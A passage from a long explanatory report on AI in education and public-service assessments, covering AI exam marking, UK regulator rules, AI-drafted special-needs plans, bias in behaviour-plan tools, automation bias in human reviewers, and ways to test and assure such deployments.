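Kofi can try this in a minute and decide whether he agrees.

An English department can test its comments on pupils' stories by removing the names from ten stories and their comments, then asking a colleague to match them. Someone guessing at random would get one right on average. If the colleague does little better, the comments are boilerplate. Matching would be easy if a model had been told to quote from each story, so the colleague should also check that the quoted words support the point.

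### How closely AI marks match examiners' marks

Fox and colleagues tested the marks that models gave, but not written comments. They used 32,534 real answers, some handwritten, to 328 mock exam questions in English Language, maths and the three sciences. Two qualified examiners had independently marked every answer. Each model received the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction, and returned a single number.

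The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (identical marks). Large disagreements lower the score much more than small ones.

| Subject | The two examiners with each other | Best model with the examiners |
|---|---|---|
| English Language | 0.65 | 0.75 (GPT-5.5) |
| Maths | 0.84 | 0.86 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

This is a strong result for AI marking. Several cheap models did about as well as an expensive one, and marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120. The English result is the least certain, because it comes from 899 answers to only eight questions. All three researchers work for Medly AI, an AI marking company whose mock exams supplied the answers.

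A model can agree with two examiners more closely than they agree with each other, even if it is no better at judging scripts than either. Each examiner is a little harsh on some scripts and a little generous on others. A model whose severity varies less from script to script will be closer to both. Pupils would benefit from that consistency, provided the model's marks reflect the right things.

A model can also get a good agreement score when its marks bunch in the middle. Suppose a model's marks correlate with each examiner's at 0.8 but are spread only 70% as widely. If the average mark is 20 out of 40, a story worth 30 gets 27 and a story worth 10 gets 13. The model would still score 0.75 on the researchers' scale, the same as GPT-5.5 in English. Fox and colleagues report how harsh or lenient each model was on the essays, but not how widely its marks were spread. A school can check for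 bunching by comparing the model's highest and lowest marks for a class with the teacher's.

Results were much worse for university essays. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had five models score 67 Italian psychology essays three times each for pertinence, coherence, originality and feasibility. The models' scores consistently showed low agreement with those of human markers, and a model often gave the same essay different scores on different attempts. The models tended to score coherence too highly. Their scores agreed moderately with one another on coherence and originality, but hardly at all on whether an essay was relevant to the task or its proposal would work. This is probably because a marker can judge coherence from the text alone, while judging relevance and feasibility requires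 knowledge of the course and the wider world.

The models in that study were older, and 67 essays is a small sample. Exam answers with detailed mark schemes are probably also easier to mark than open-ended essays. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution, so a school can't treat the figures for GCSE mock exams as evidence about its own history coursework.

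### What agreement leaves out

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), models tended to give lower marks than human raters. If a model lowers every pupil's mark by the same amount, a school can correct this by adding marks. The lower marks are unfair only if the model marks some pupils and a more lenient teacher marks the rest. The evidence on essay length is mixed. The model's marks depended less on length than the human marks did in one set of essays, but somewhat more in another set, written by learners of English.

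A gap between AI and human marks is harder to correct when it differs between groups of pupils. *Principles of AI use in marking*, Joanna Williamson's working paper for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4o predicted writers' ethnicity better than it predicted their essays' marks. The gap also differed between the predicted groups, though nobody could tell which features of the writing were responsible. Hiding pupils' names may therefore not be enough, although GPT-4o is now an old model. Fox and colleagues do not break their results down by pupil group. A school that wants to use AI marks should compare them with its teachers' marks for groups such as pupils still learning English.

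Williamson argues that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that an AI marker is valid. Two examiners usually disagree because of their individual habits, but a model may also disagree with an examiner because of something it does to every script, such as penalising unusual grammar. A model could base its mark on the first half of an answer and ignore the rest. A school can test for this by replacing the second half of a few good essays with weak paragraphs on the same subject and checking whether the marks fall.

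Pupils may also change how they write once they know software will mark their work. Williamson gives the example of pupils who learn to write in a bland or flowery style because the system rewards it. No test on existing scripts can detect this, because the pupils who wrote them expected a human reader.

### What exam regulators allow

In England, AI may help mark pupils' work but may not be the only marker. Ofqual (2024) told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules, partly because the rules require human judgement. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. In January, Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for training markers and checking their work, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Its July update did not change this approach, according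 to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

The rule also covers coursework. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), guidance from the body that represents the main exam boards, lets schools decide whether teachers may use AI to help them mark. Teachers who use it must still read all of the work and decide the mark themselves, whatever the AI tool suggests.

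This permission caused a row in November 2026. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a leading London school, called it preposterous and said there was no evidence that general chatbots can mark fairly or accurately, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*. He also noted that the education secretary had told Parliament she did not think AI had a place in marking. JCQ replied that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking.

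Van Reyk goes too far in saying there is no evidence, because the GCSE study tested general models with a very simple prompt. However, that study covered exam answers, and coursework is often much longer and less uniform. His stronger objection is that teachers have had no training in marking with AI and may use any tool they like. JCQ's reply is stricter than its April 2025 guidance, which rules out AI only as the *sole* marker. The guidance doesn't make clear whether a teacher may start from the AI tool's mark and adjust it.

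Teachers have to read everything, which limits how much time they can save. Most of the saving has to come from having AI write the comments, which the GCSE study didn't test.

Checking human marks is a safer use of a model. An examiner marks as usual, a model marks the same script, and a senior examiner rereads it if the two marks are far apart. A poor model wastes the senior examiner's time, but it can't change a mark on its own. The system will miss any mistake that the examiner and the model both make.

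Someone also has to monitor the marking software, even when it only matches answers against a list. In June 2026 Ofqual fined Cambridge English £875,000 after such a system, which used no AI, wrongly marked 93,865 responses in the listening and reading papers of its IELTS language test. The errors continued for about two years before anyone noticed. The system gave 62,794 people incorrect results, and 21,717 of them later had their overall score corrected.

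### What a support plan has to contain

Marking errors can affect a pupil's grade, and a poor support plan can affect every school day for a year. American pupils who need special education because of a disability have an individualized education program (IEP). Federal law requires it to describe how the child is doing, set measurable annual goals, explain how the school will measure progress, and list the services the child will get, with their frequency, location and duration. Government Technology reports that 7.5 million pupils, or 15% of those in public schools, came under this requirement in 2022–23, and that an IEP can be 50 pages long.

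In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that an IEP must aim for progress appropriate in light of the child's circumstances. Endrew was autistic, and his parents had complained that his IEPs largely repeated the same goals from year to year.

In England, children who need more support than schools ordinarily provide can get an education, health and care plan (EHC plan). The plan must set out the views and hopes of the child and parents, the child's needs, the outcomes the support should achieve, and the support itself. The council must legally secure the educational support in the plan, so the wording has to be specific enough for a parent to tell whether the child is getting it. "Regular speech therapy" could mean once a week or once a term, so a parent would struggle to enforce it.

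### Why teachers use AI for these plans

In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, 57% of American special education teachers had used AI in 2024–25 to help with IEPs or with 504 plans, which set out adjustments for pupils with disabilities, up from 39% a year earlier. The survey included 275 special education teachers (Education Week, 2025), so even with a random sample the true share could be about six percentage points higher or lower. According to Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs* (2025), teachers used AI to summarise plans, find trends in pupils' progress and choose accommodations, among other tasks. Choosing an accommodation means making a recommendation about the child, so it needs more evidence than a summary does.

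Teachers have good reasons to want help. Michigan Public (2026) describes a growing number who use AI to get through paperwork faster. Edutopia cites a 2024 study in which over half of special educators did not feel ready to write an IEP on their own after their training. It is therefore fair to compare an AI-assisted plan with what a tired or inexperienced teacher would have written alone. Endrew's plans show how repetitive that could be.

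K-12 Dive reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology warns about legal breaches, privacy and bias, but also counts clearer communication with parents among AI's advantages. Most families find an IEP full of phrases like "expressive language deficits" hard to understand, and a model can put it into plain English or another language. The teacher should still compare the two versions, because rewording can change the meaning, as it did in the simplified summary in *Re B*.

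### A measurable goal with nothing behind it

In this invented example, Rosa is eight and has an IEP meeting coming up. Her teacher has these notes:

In writing on 14 January, R sat with her pencil down until the aide read the instructions out, then wrote three lines. The same thing happened on Thursday. She started a maths sheet with pictures by herself.

A model turns them into a goal:

> Rosa will improve her task engagement and independence by starting classroom activities with 80% accuracy in 4 out of 5 opportunities, with appropriate adult support.

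It's unclear what starting an activity with 80% accuracy would mean, though the numbers make the goal look measurable. The numbers didn't come from the notes. The notes suggest that Rosa can't read the instructions, but "task engagement" suggests that she lacks motivation.

To write a better goal, the teacher has to collect information that no model could give her. Over two weeks she counts how often Rosa starts within two minutes without an adult's help. The results are 2 out of 10 writing tasks and 7 out of 10 maths sheets with pictures. She then writes:

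> Rosa starts 2 out of 10 writing tasks within two minutes without help. With a strip of pictures beside the written instructions, she will start 7 out of 10 by 12 June. Her class teacher will check ten tasks each month.

| Part of the goal | AI draft | Teacher's version | Grounds for the teacher's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Task engagement | Starting when instructions are in words | Notes from 14 January and the Thursday after |
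| Baseline | None | 2 out of 10 | Two weeks of counting |
| Support | Appropriate adult support | A picture strip | She starts maths sheets that have pictures |
| Target | 80% accuracy, 4 out of 5 opportunities | 7 out of 10 | Her current rate on those maths sheets |
| Review | None | Monthly count, ending 12 June | A named person who does the counting |

The teacher may be wrong about the pictures. Perhaps Rosa starts maths sheets because she likes maths. If she still starts only 2 out of 10 writing tasks in March, the monthly count will show that the strip isn't working, and the teacher can try something else. Under the AI draft, an adult could read instructions to Rosa all year and report that she had received appropriate support.

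Once the teacher has the counts, she can use a language model to turn them into a well-worded goal and a short explanation for Rosa's parents. She could also ask it which parts of the goal lack a baseline, a date or a named person, because finding those gaps requires only the text.

Some research is more favourable to AI-written goals. Michigan Public mentions work at the University of Virginia and the University of Central Florida showing that AI can help special education teachers when they use it appropriately. According to Edutopia, the Virginia researchers asked experienced special education teachers to write IEP goals as part of a test of how AI would perform.

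The value of such comparisons depends on whether the raters know the child. A rater who has only a short written profile can judge whether a goal is clear, measurable and relevant to the profile, which is useful because many teachers struggle to write such goals. But the rater might well approve the AI draft for Rosa, because it includes a percentage and a number of opportunities, and a profile that mentions "difficulty starting tasks" would not reveal the mistake. Before relying on a favourable result, a school should ask who rated the goals and what they knew about the child. It could also run its own comparison by having each pupil's teacher and parents rate two unlabelled drafts.

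### Behaviour plans that differed by name

In August 2025 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for children, published a test of four AI teacher assistants, including Google's Gemini in Google Classroom and MagicSchool. The testers asked for strategies to manage pupils' behaviour and varied the pupils' names. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), the tools suggested more punitive measures for pupils with names typical of Black Americans and more supportive ones for pupils whose names suggested they were white. Privacy International's article of the same title adds that the plans for the second group focused on calming the situation, while those for the first recommended "immediate" responses.

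The companies said they could not reproduce the result. This may be true, since models' answers vary between runs and developers change their products without notice. A swap test with repeated runs and reworded prompts could settle whether a given version of a tool produces the result, and a school district that buys the tool can ask the supplier for the test results.

A request for a behaviour plan often contains little more than a name and a complaint. A model can then only suggest what is typical, and the name is one of the few details that could change its answer. More detail about the child would improve the plan and would probably reduce the name's influence, though the school should test that too. Suppose Rosa starts tearing up her worksheets. A plan based on that alone might recommend a warning and then the loss of her break. If the teacher has noted that she tears up only the sheets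 without pictures, the obvious first step is to add pictures to them.

Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use AI to generate IEPs, 504 plans, behaviour plans or progress reports, because these documents draw on several sources over a long period and the tools work from limited information. This advice is sound for a chatbot that gets three lines of notes, but it applies less clearly to a system that receives every report on the child.

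### English councils' drafting tools

Several English councils are trying such systems for EHC plans. The technology company Agilisys (2025) sells one that drafts a plan from the views of the child and parents and from professional reports, such as those from speech therapists, occupational therapists and mental health services. A council caseworker then reviews and refines the draft. BBC's *Council trialling AI for special needs reports* covered a trial in Somerset, where the parent carers' forum was concerned about sharing sensitive data but willing to see how well the tool worked. Islington Council has been trialling a similar tool, and in January 2026 one council's director for children and families approved the purchase of another, according to Open Council Network's *Deployment of Conversation to Assessment and Education Health and Care Plan Report* (2026).

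The councils use AI mainly to reduce delays. Stephenson (2025) reports that Plymouth, which turned to AI to reduce a backlog, had received nearly 90 assessment requests a month, and that inspectors had found widespread failings in its services in 2023. Children waiting for a plan may lack the support it would secure, so faster drafting could help them a lot.

Agilisys says that its tool saves 80% of the time on an average plan. It quotes the leader of a council's special needs team, who used to spend about a day on each plan and can now manage "two or even three a day", a smaller saving of half to two thirds. Agilisys also says that by July 2026 councils had used the tool 6,939 times in a school year, but these figures don't measure whether the plans fit the children.

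A caseworker can check the most important part of a draft without rereading every report from the beginning. She lists each amount of support the professionals recommended, including who should provide it, how often and for how long, then looks for each item in the draft. If a therapist recommended 30 minutes a week with a speech and language therapist and the draft has only "regular speech and language input", she restores the therapist's wording. If the therapist wrote only "regular input", the caseworker has to phone and ask how much the child needs.

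## Making human review and appeals catch the errors

A council that drafts EHC plans with AI relies on a caseworker to catch the mistakes. Nearly every policy on AI-written assessments includes a similar safeguard, but it sometimes fails. In Victoria, a team manager read and approved the report about the doll. The Cornwall expert didn't notice that two of her reports still contained Copilot's remarks on its own drafts.

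Nobody has published evidence on how often this happens in Britain. Sargeant's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), the Nuffield Foundation's evidence review from July, maps 45 tools. Developers describe 17 as including human review and 10 as having none, and the position is unclear for the other 18. These descriptions cover only how the tools are designed, so reviewers could barely be reading the output even for the 17. Only seven tools have a public evaluation, and 22 of the 27 in live use have none. Sargeant found no UK evaluation of a deployed tool that tested whether human oversight works. She also found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affect the people whose cases go through them.

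The Home Office came closest when it piloted two AI tools for asylum decision-makers. Its evaluators asked staff in interviews whether they relied on the tools too much, and nobody who used the summarising tool felt that a summary had influenced a decision. But people can't report an influence they didn't notice, and the evaluators wanted further monitoring in any full rollout. Some organisations may have tested their reviewers without publishing the results.

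### How professionals respond to wrong AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. The best recent experiments on it involve doctors, so any conclusion about social workers or teachers is an inference from those results.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. Each of 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six patients. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Using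 ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial shows that training and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT's advice did not protect the doctors from its errors. Because both groups had access to ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the bias more directly, because pathology experts gave their own estimate before they saw the AI tool's. They judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the tool's 67 times. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times (7% of all assessments). The rate must be higher among the assessments where the tool was wrong, since experts could be misled only in those. Time pressure did not make these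 switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Experience reduces the bias towards accepting AI suggestions but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review also notes that none of the studies it covers tested whether fluent AI text strengthens this bias, which is the question most relevant to a council.

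Other research is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing realistic work found weak evidence of the bias or none. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This makes wholesale copying unlikely but doesn't show whether the doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes.

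These results suggest that an assessor who has met the family will do better than the worst figures. A manager who approves fifty assessments of people she has never met is more like the online workers. The assessments are also harder for her to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Reviewers can also be too suspicious. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that under several of the conditions tested, experienced tutors went wrong despite a correct AI suggestion more often than lay people did. Deleting true statements about Mrs Hale's falls does as much harm as leaving in a false one.

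What reviewers see on the screen affects how well they perform. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged across three different models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, though the true benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points. The traffic light would not help with errors that all three models miss.

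*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) suggests a simpler design, in which reviewers see the AI's evidence but not its verdict. In the study, people checked factual claims on which an AI system had low confidence. Seeing only the evidence it had collected raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims where its verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. No other form of help in the study did both. A drafting tool could do the same by showing the matching transcript passage beside each sentence about Mrs Hale, with no tick or score to suggest that someone has already checked the sentence.

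### Public confidence in human review

People strongly prefer AI-written notes that a person has reviewed. Meers and colleagues recruited 1,127 carers in England and analysed 1,102 responses. Each carer read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an hour-long needs assessment at home. In the first version, the social worker typed notes on a laptop. In the second, AI software summarised a recording of the assessment, and the social worker reviewed the summary and corrected it where necessary. In the third, she used the AI summary without checking it against the recording.

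The carers then rated the fairness of the process from 1 to 5 on nine measures. The table shows five of them. The last column compares how far the rating fell from typed notes to unreviewed AI notes with how much of that drop disappeared when the social worker reviewed the summary.

| The process | Typed notes | AI, reviewed | AI, not reviewed | Share of the drop that review restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
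| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 | All |
| Was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 | All |
| Gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 | 78% |
| Treated Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 | 67% |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 | 39% |

Reviewed AI notes did not differ significantly from typed ones on six of the nine measures. (The article's text gives the number as five but lists six.) Review made no significant difference to whether carers thought the process collected only the minimum necessary information. It also restored little of the lost confidence in privacy, which is understandable, since correcting a summary doesn't undo the recording. The carers came from an online panel and judged an imaginary case, though about half cared for someone who had been through a needs assessment.

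The carers were told that the social worker made sure the summary was accurate, so they were rating a review that works. Nobody has measured how often real reviewers achieve this. A council that promises human review will therefore probably gain the public's confidence regardless of how many errors its reviewers catch.

The law can also encourage weak checks. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) describes American bills under which any human review of a document, such as a healthcare record, removes the duty to disclose that AI was used. Even if the reviewer only skimmed the record, patients would not have to be told about the AI, although knowing might have made them read it carefully. Other bills require more of the reviewer. One in Washington State would stop schools from disciplining pupils based on an algorithm's predictions or scores unless a person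 has investigated independently and considered the context.

### Whether staff should be free to ignore AI advice

A reviewer also needs to know whether she may overrule the AI tool when she disagrees with it. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (Byrnes and Robinson, 2025) argues that neither answer works for programs that would learn from cases labelled by clinical ethicists and then advise hospital staff on new ones.

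Their example is a 17-year-old with HIV who began refusing the drugs he had taken all his life. His refusal distressed the nurses, and so did the thought of forcing him. A human ethicist helped them see why this case was unusual. Staff can sometimes justify forcing a single life-saving dose on a distressed patient, but these drugs would help only if he took them twice a day indefinitely, which would require his cooperation.

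Suppose the nurses had asked a program instead. If they were free to ignore its answer, Byrnes and Robinson expect that they would follow it only when they already agreed, which would make asking pointless. If they had to obey, nothing would stop them from acting on a wrong answer, such as an instruction to force the drugs on him. Byrnes and Robinson also worry that the program could not explain why one consideration outweighed another, so the nurses could not justify the decision to his family.

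The evidence doesn't fit the claim that optional advice is pointless. The pathology experts were free to ignore the AI tool, and 29 times it led them to correct a mistake. In the Pakistani trial, doctors followed optional advice they should have rejected, which is the opposite of the problem Byrnes and Robinson predict. Advice can also be useful to someone who doesn't follow it. If Mrs Hale's assessor recommends an alarm and a model recommends a care home, the assessor has a reason to reread the file before she signs.

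Byrnes and Robinson accept that hospital staff may ignore human ethicists too, but reply that an ethicist gives reasons, which staff are under pressure to answer, and learns about the case by talking to the people involved. This clearly distinguishes an ethicist from a program that returns only a verdict, but less clearly from current language models, which can give reasons and ask questions. Byrnes and Robinson regard a language model's reasons as rationalisation, like those of an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean so that he can play golf, then searches online for a respectable explanation. But a colleague can check whether that explanation justifies a caesarean for this patient. An assessor can check a model's reasons in the same way if she has the record and enough time.

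The argument against binding advice is stronger. If a council required its staff to follow the model, Mrs Hale would get two care visits a week from strangers, and the assessor who knew better could not change that. Her right to appeal would be some safeguard, but she would be asking the council to overrule a system it had ordered its own staff to obey. Byrnes and Robinson add that having ethicists recheck every answer would defeat the purpose of the program, which was to save the cost of employing ethicists.

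Advice that is officially optional can become binding in practice. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a conversation with a manager, busy staff will usually accept. Sargeant cites the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that managers may raise caseloads when a transcription tool saves time, leaving less time for checking. Khan mentions that an early version of a Californian bill on critical infrastructure would have banned performance targets that might push workers to accept a model's recommendations.

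A council could adopt the same ban for assessments and ask for an equally short written reason whether the assessor accepts or rejects the advice. It could also have the assessor record her own recommendation before she sees the model's, so that a manager can find the cases where she changed her mind and ask why. This doesn't prevent automation bias, since the pathology experts did the same and still gave up 38 correct answers.

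### Measuring what reviewers catch

Suppose a council produces 10,000 assessments a year with AI help, and 300 of them (3%) contain a serious unsupported statement. If reviewers catch 70% of these, 90 get through. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce that to 27, but only if the statements the first reviewer missed were no harder to spot than the others. In practice, a sentence that sounds plausible to one reviewer will often sound plausible to another.

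A council can't take the 70% from published research because the figures vary too much. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, which would mean reviewers removed nearly nine tenths of them. But *One note in three* (2026) cites a software vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Either the clinicians missed most of the errors or the software raised many false alarms.

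Planting known errors removes this doubt. A council could run the test as follows:

1. Choose closed cases with complete records, and have two experienced assessors correct the AI drafts until both accept every sentence.
2. Plant one serious error in about half of the drafts. Include omissions as well as inventions, and leave the other drafts as they are.
3. Give the drafts to the usual reviewers, with the records, instructions and time they normally get.
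4. Count the planted errors they catch and the sound sentences they wrongly change, and record how long each review takes.
5. Show the reviewers what they missed, then delete the altered drafts so that none ends up in a real file.

Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so their everyday results may be worse than their test results. The council can reduce this effect by announcing that it will run tests during the year without giving dates. If it mixes altered drafts with current work, someone has to stop the altered drafts before they reach a family.

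The results might look like this invented set, with 20 planted errors of each kind:

| Planted error | Example from a draft about Mrs Hale | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "She manages the stairs without help" | 17 of 20 |
| Wrong rule | The falls policy "requires" a home visit | 13 of 20 |
| Omission | Nothing about the hour on the floor | 8 of 20 |
| Wrong weight | Her daughter's visits "greatly reduce the risk" | 6 of 20 |

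The reviewers caught 55% of the planted errors overall, but a council that had planted only invented facts would have reported 85%. The figures are also rough. The reviewers caught 8 of the 20 omissions, so the true rate for omissions could be from about 22% to 61%. The pattern is still clear enough to act on. The council could have reviewers read the notes first and write down the most important facts, then check whether the draft includes them and gives them enough weight.

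Omissions are also hard to find outside invented examples. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words, averaging 62%. Missing words are easier to notice than missing facts, because the surrounding text can show that a word is gone. AI checkers alone don't solve the problem, since the best ones in the paper's own tests caught only about 25–37% of omissions.

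People and software may do better together. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built software that flags unsupported sentences in a medical summary and important source sentences that the summary may have left out. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without flags and 60.3% with them, and the flags did not make the reviews longer. Together, the clinicians and the flags identified 79.0% of the omissions, but achieving that rate depends on someone acting on the flags.

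The software is less helpful with long records. It flagged roughly two thirds of the sentences as possible omissions in hospital discharge records that averaged about 360 sentences, so a reviewer would still have to read most of the record. The file on a child in care can be far longer.

Recording the time matters because careful review can use up the time saved in drafting. *For the record* mentions a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research on 146,000 patient conversations suggesting that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than they would writing their own. The council should therefore also time some assessors writing from scratch.

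The council can then work out how much time better checking would take. If ten more minutes on each of the 10,000 assessments raised the catch rate from 70% to 85%, reviewers would catch 45 more errors for about 1,670 hours of work, or 37 hours per error. That is little time to spend on catching an error that could separate a child from his parents. For less serious errors, the council might spend the extra minutes only on assessments that recommend a major change in someone's life.

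A manager who samples sentences at random needs a bigger sample than she might expect. If 2% of sentences are unsupported, the chance that 20 sampled sentences are all sound is 0.98^20, or 67%, so a check of 20 finds an unsupported sentence only about a third of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, she has to check 149.

This assumes that she recognises every unsupported sentence she reads. If she recognises only 70% of them, she has about a one in four chance of catching at least one in a sample of 20, and she needs to read 213 sentences to raise that chance to 95%. She should also draw the sentences from many assessments, because one bad draft can contain several faults.

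Random samples can estimate how common errors are across a service, but they work poorly for checking one person's assessment. A random sample of sentences from Mrs Hale's assessment may include the one about her porridge and miss the one about suicide. Before approving the assessment, a reviewer should check every sentence that the recommendation depends on.

### The assessed person as a checker

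People being assessed are well placed to catch errors that reviewers tend to miss. Mrs Hale would notice at once if a draft left out the hour she spent on the floor. A manager could find the omission only by reading the notes, and only if the assessor had recorded the hour there. In their comments, some carers in Meers and colleagues' experiment asked that the assessed person automatically receive a copy of the summary and have a chance to correct it.

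To do this, Mrs Hale has to know that AI helped to write the assessment, see both the draft and the record behind it, and have an easy way to reply. The council could send her a letter like this one:

> We used AI software to help write the enclosed assessment, and it can make mistakes. Is anything wrong? Have we left out anything important? The notes of our visit are enclosed too, and you can ask to hear the recording until 14 March. Please phone Dawn, or tell her when she visits on Tuesday. We won't decide about your support before then, and disagreeing with us will not change the help you get now.

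The question about what is missing is included because people asked to check a document tend to look only at what it contains. The deadline gives Mrs Hale time to object before the council deletes the audio. With some exceptions, UK data protection law already lets people request their personal data and corrections to it, but an organisation normally has a month to reply. Mrs Hale shouldn't have to make a formal request to see an assessment of her own needs.

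A correction has to reach everything that depended on the mistake. If Mrs Hale writes back that her daughter will stop coming on Fridays, the assessor has to reconsider the recommendation as well as the sentence about visits, and tell anyone who received the earlier version, such as the GP.

Some replies will dispute the draft. Mr Lowe might deny that Jamie took three months to settle with his foster carers, though their daily notes record it. The assessor doesn't have to accept his version, but she should put it beside theirs and explain which she believes. Sometimes she can't share the whole draft. If a mother has described violence by her partner, sending him her account could put her in danger.

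The people with the most to lose are often the least able to object. Jamie is four, some older people have dementia, and the parents in *Re B* have learning difficulties. Others stay silent because they fear losing their care or contact with a child. In the Moroccan woman's asylum case, nobody noticed at first that the country note did not exist, even with an appeal under way.

Unclear decisions also make it harder to appeal. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of people who use the American food assistance programme SNAP, found that they struggled with the bureaucratic language of decision letters. They also found it hard to predict how caseworkers would treat them, because caseworkers interpreted the same policy differently. The study suggests that language models could explain how a decision applies to a person's own circumstances. That would help many people to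 object, as long as someone checks that the explanation matches the decision.

An appeals system can leave most of the remaining errors among the people it serves worst. Suppose 45 of the 90 faulty assessments concern people who are confident with officials or have a relative to help, and 60% of them get the error corrected. The other 45 concern people without these advantages, and only 20% of them get a correction. Appeals then correct 36 assessments and leave 54 uncorrected, 36 of them about people in the second group. A manager who saw few complaints from that group might wrongly conclude that its assessments were more accurate.

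The council can look for these errors without waiting for complaints. Each month it could choose 50 people at random from those who didn't object, and have a reviewer who played no part in the assessment phone or visit them. An interpreter or advocate could join if needed. The reviewer would read out the main facts and the recommendation, then ask what is wrong and what is missing. For someone like Jamie, who can't answer for himself, the reviewer could ask his foster carers and his father separately.

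## Building an assurance case for a deployment

Tracing facts, swapping details and phoning people who didn't object each check one part of a council's process. Before staff use an AI tool on Mrs Hale's assessment, somebody has to decide whether the combined results are good enough. Aircraft and nuclear plant engineers make similar decisions with an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each claim.

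### The parts of an assurance case

In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry led Britain's offshore industry to adopt safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022, *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*). In the 1990s the University of York developed a widely used way of drawing them, as a tree in which the main claim divides into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence.

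Suppose a council claims that the facts in its AI drafts are reliable. The context is the tool, staff and clients that the claim covers. The evidence might be that staff checked 300 factual sentences and found two without support. The argument is the reason this evidence supports the claim, here that the sentences were a random sample and staff checked them against recordings. People often leave the argument out because it seems obvious. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, illustrate the need for it with a knock at the door, which is good evidence that your friend has arrived only if you were expecting her at about that time.

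The last part covers the doubts that would defeat the claim, which engineers call defeaters. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a batch of drafts full of invented facts. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, if staff took the 300 sentences from drafts they had already corrected, the check would no longer support the claim that the drafts are reliable, though they may still be.

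Assurance cases can be very long. The safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Yu and colleagues note that reviewers who have to search such a document for its argument may mainly check its presentation. An assurance case can therefore pass a surface check as easily as an assessment can, so a council should keep its own to a few pages.

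### From safety to ethics

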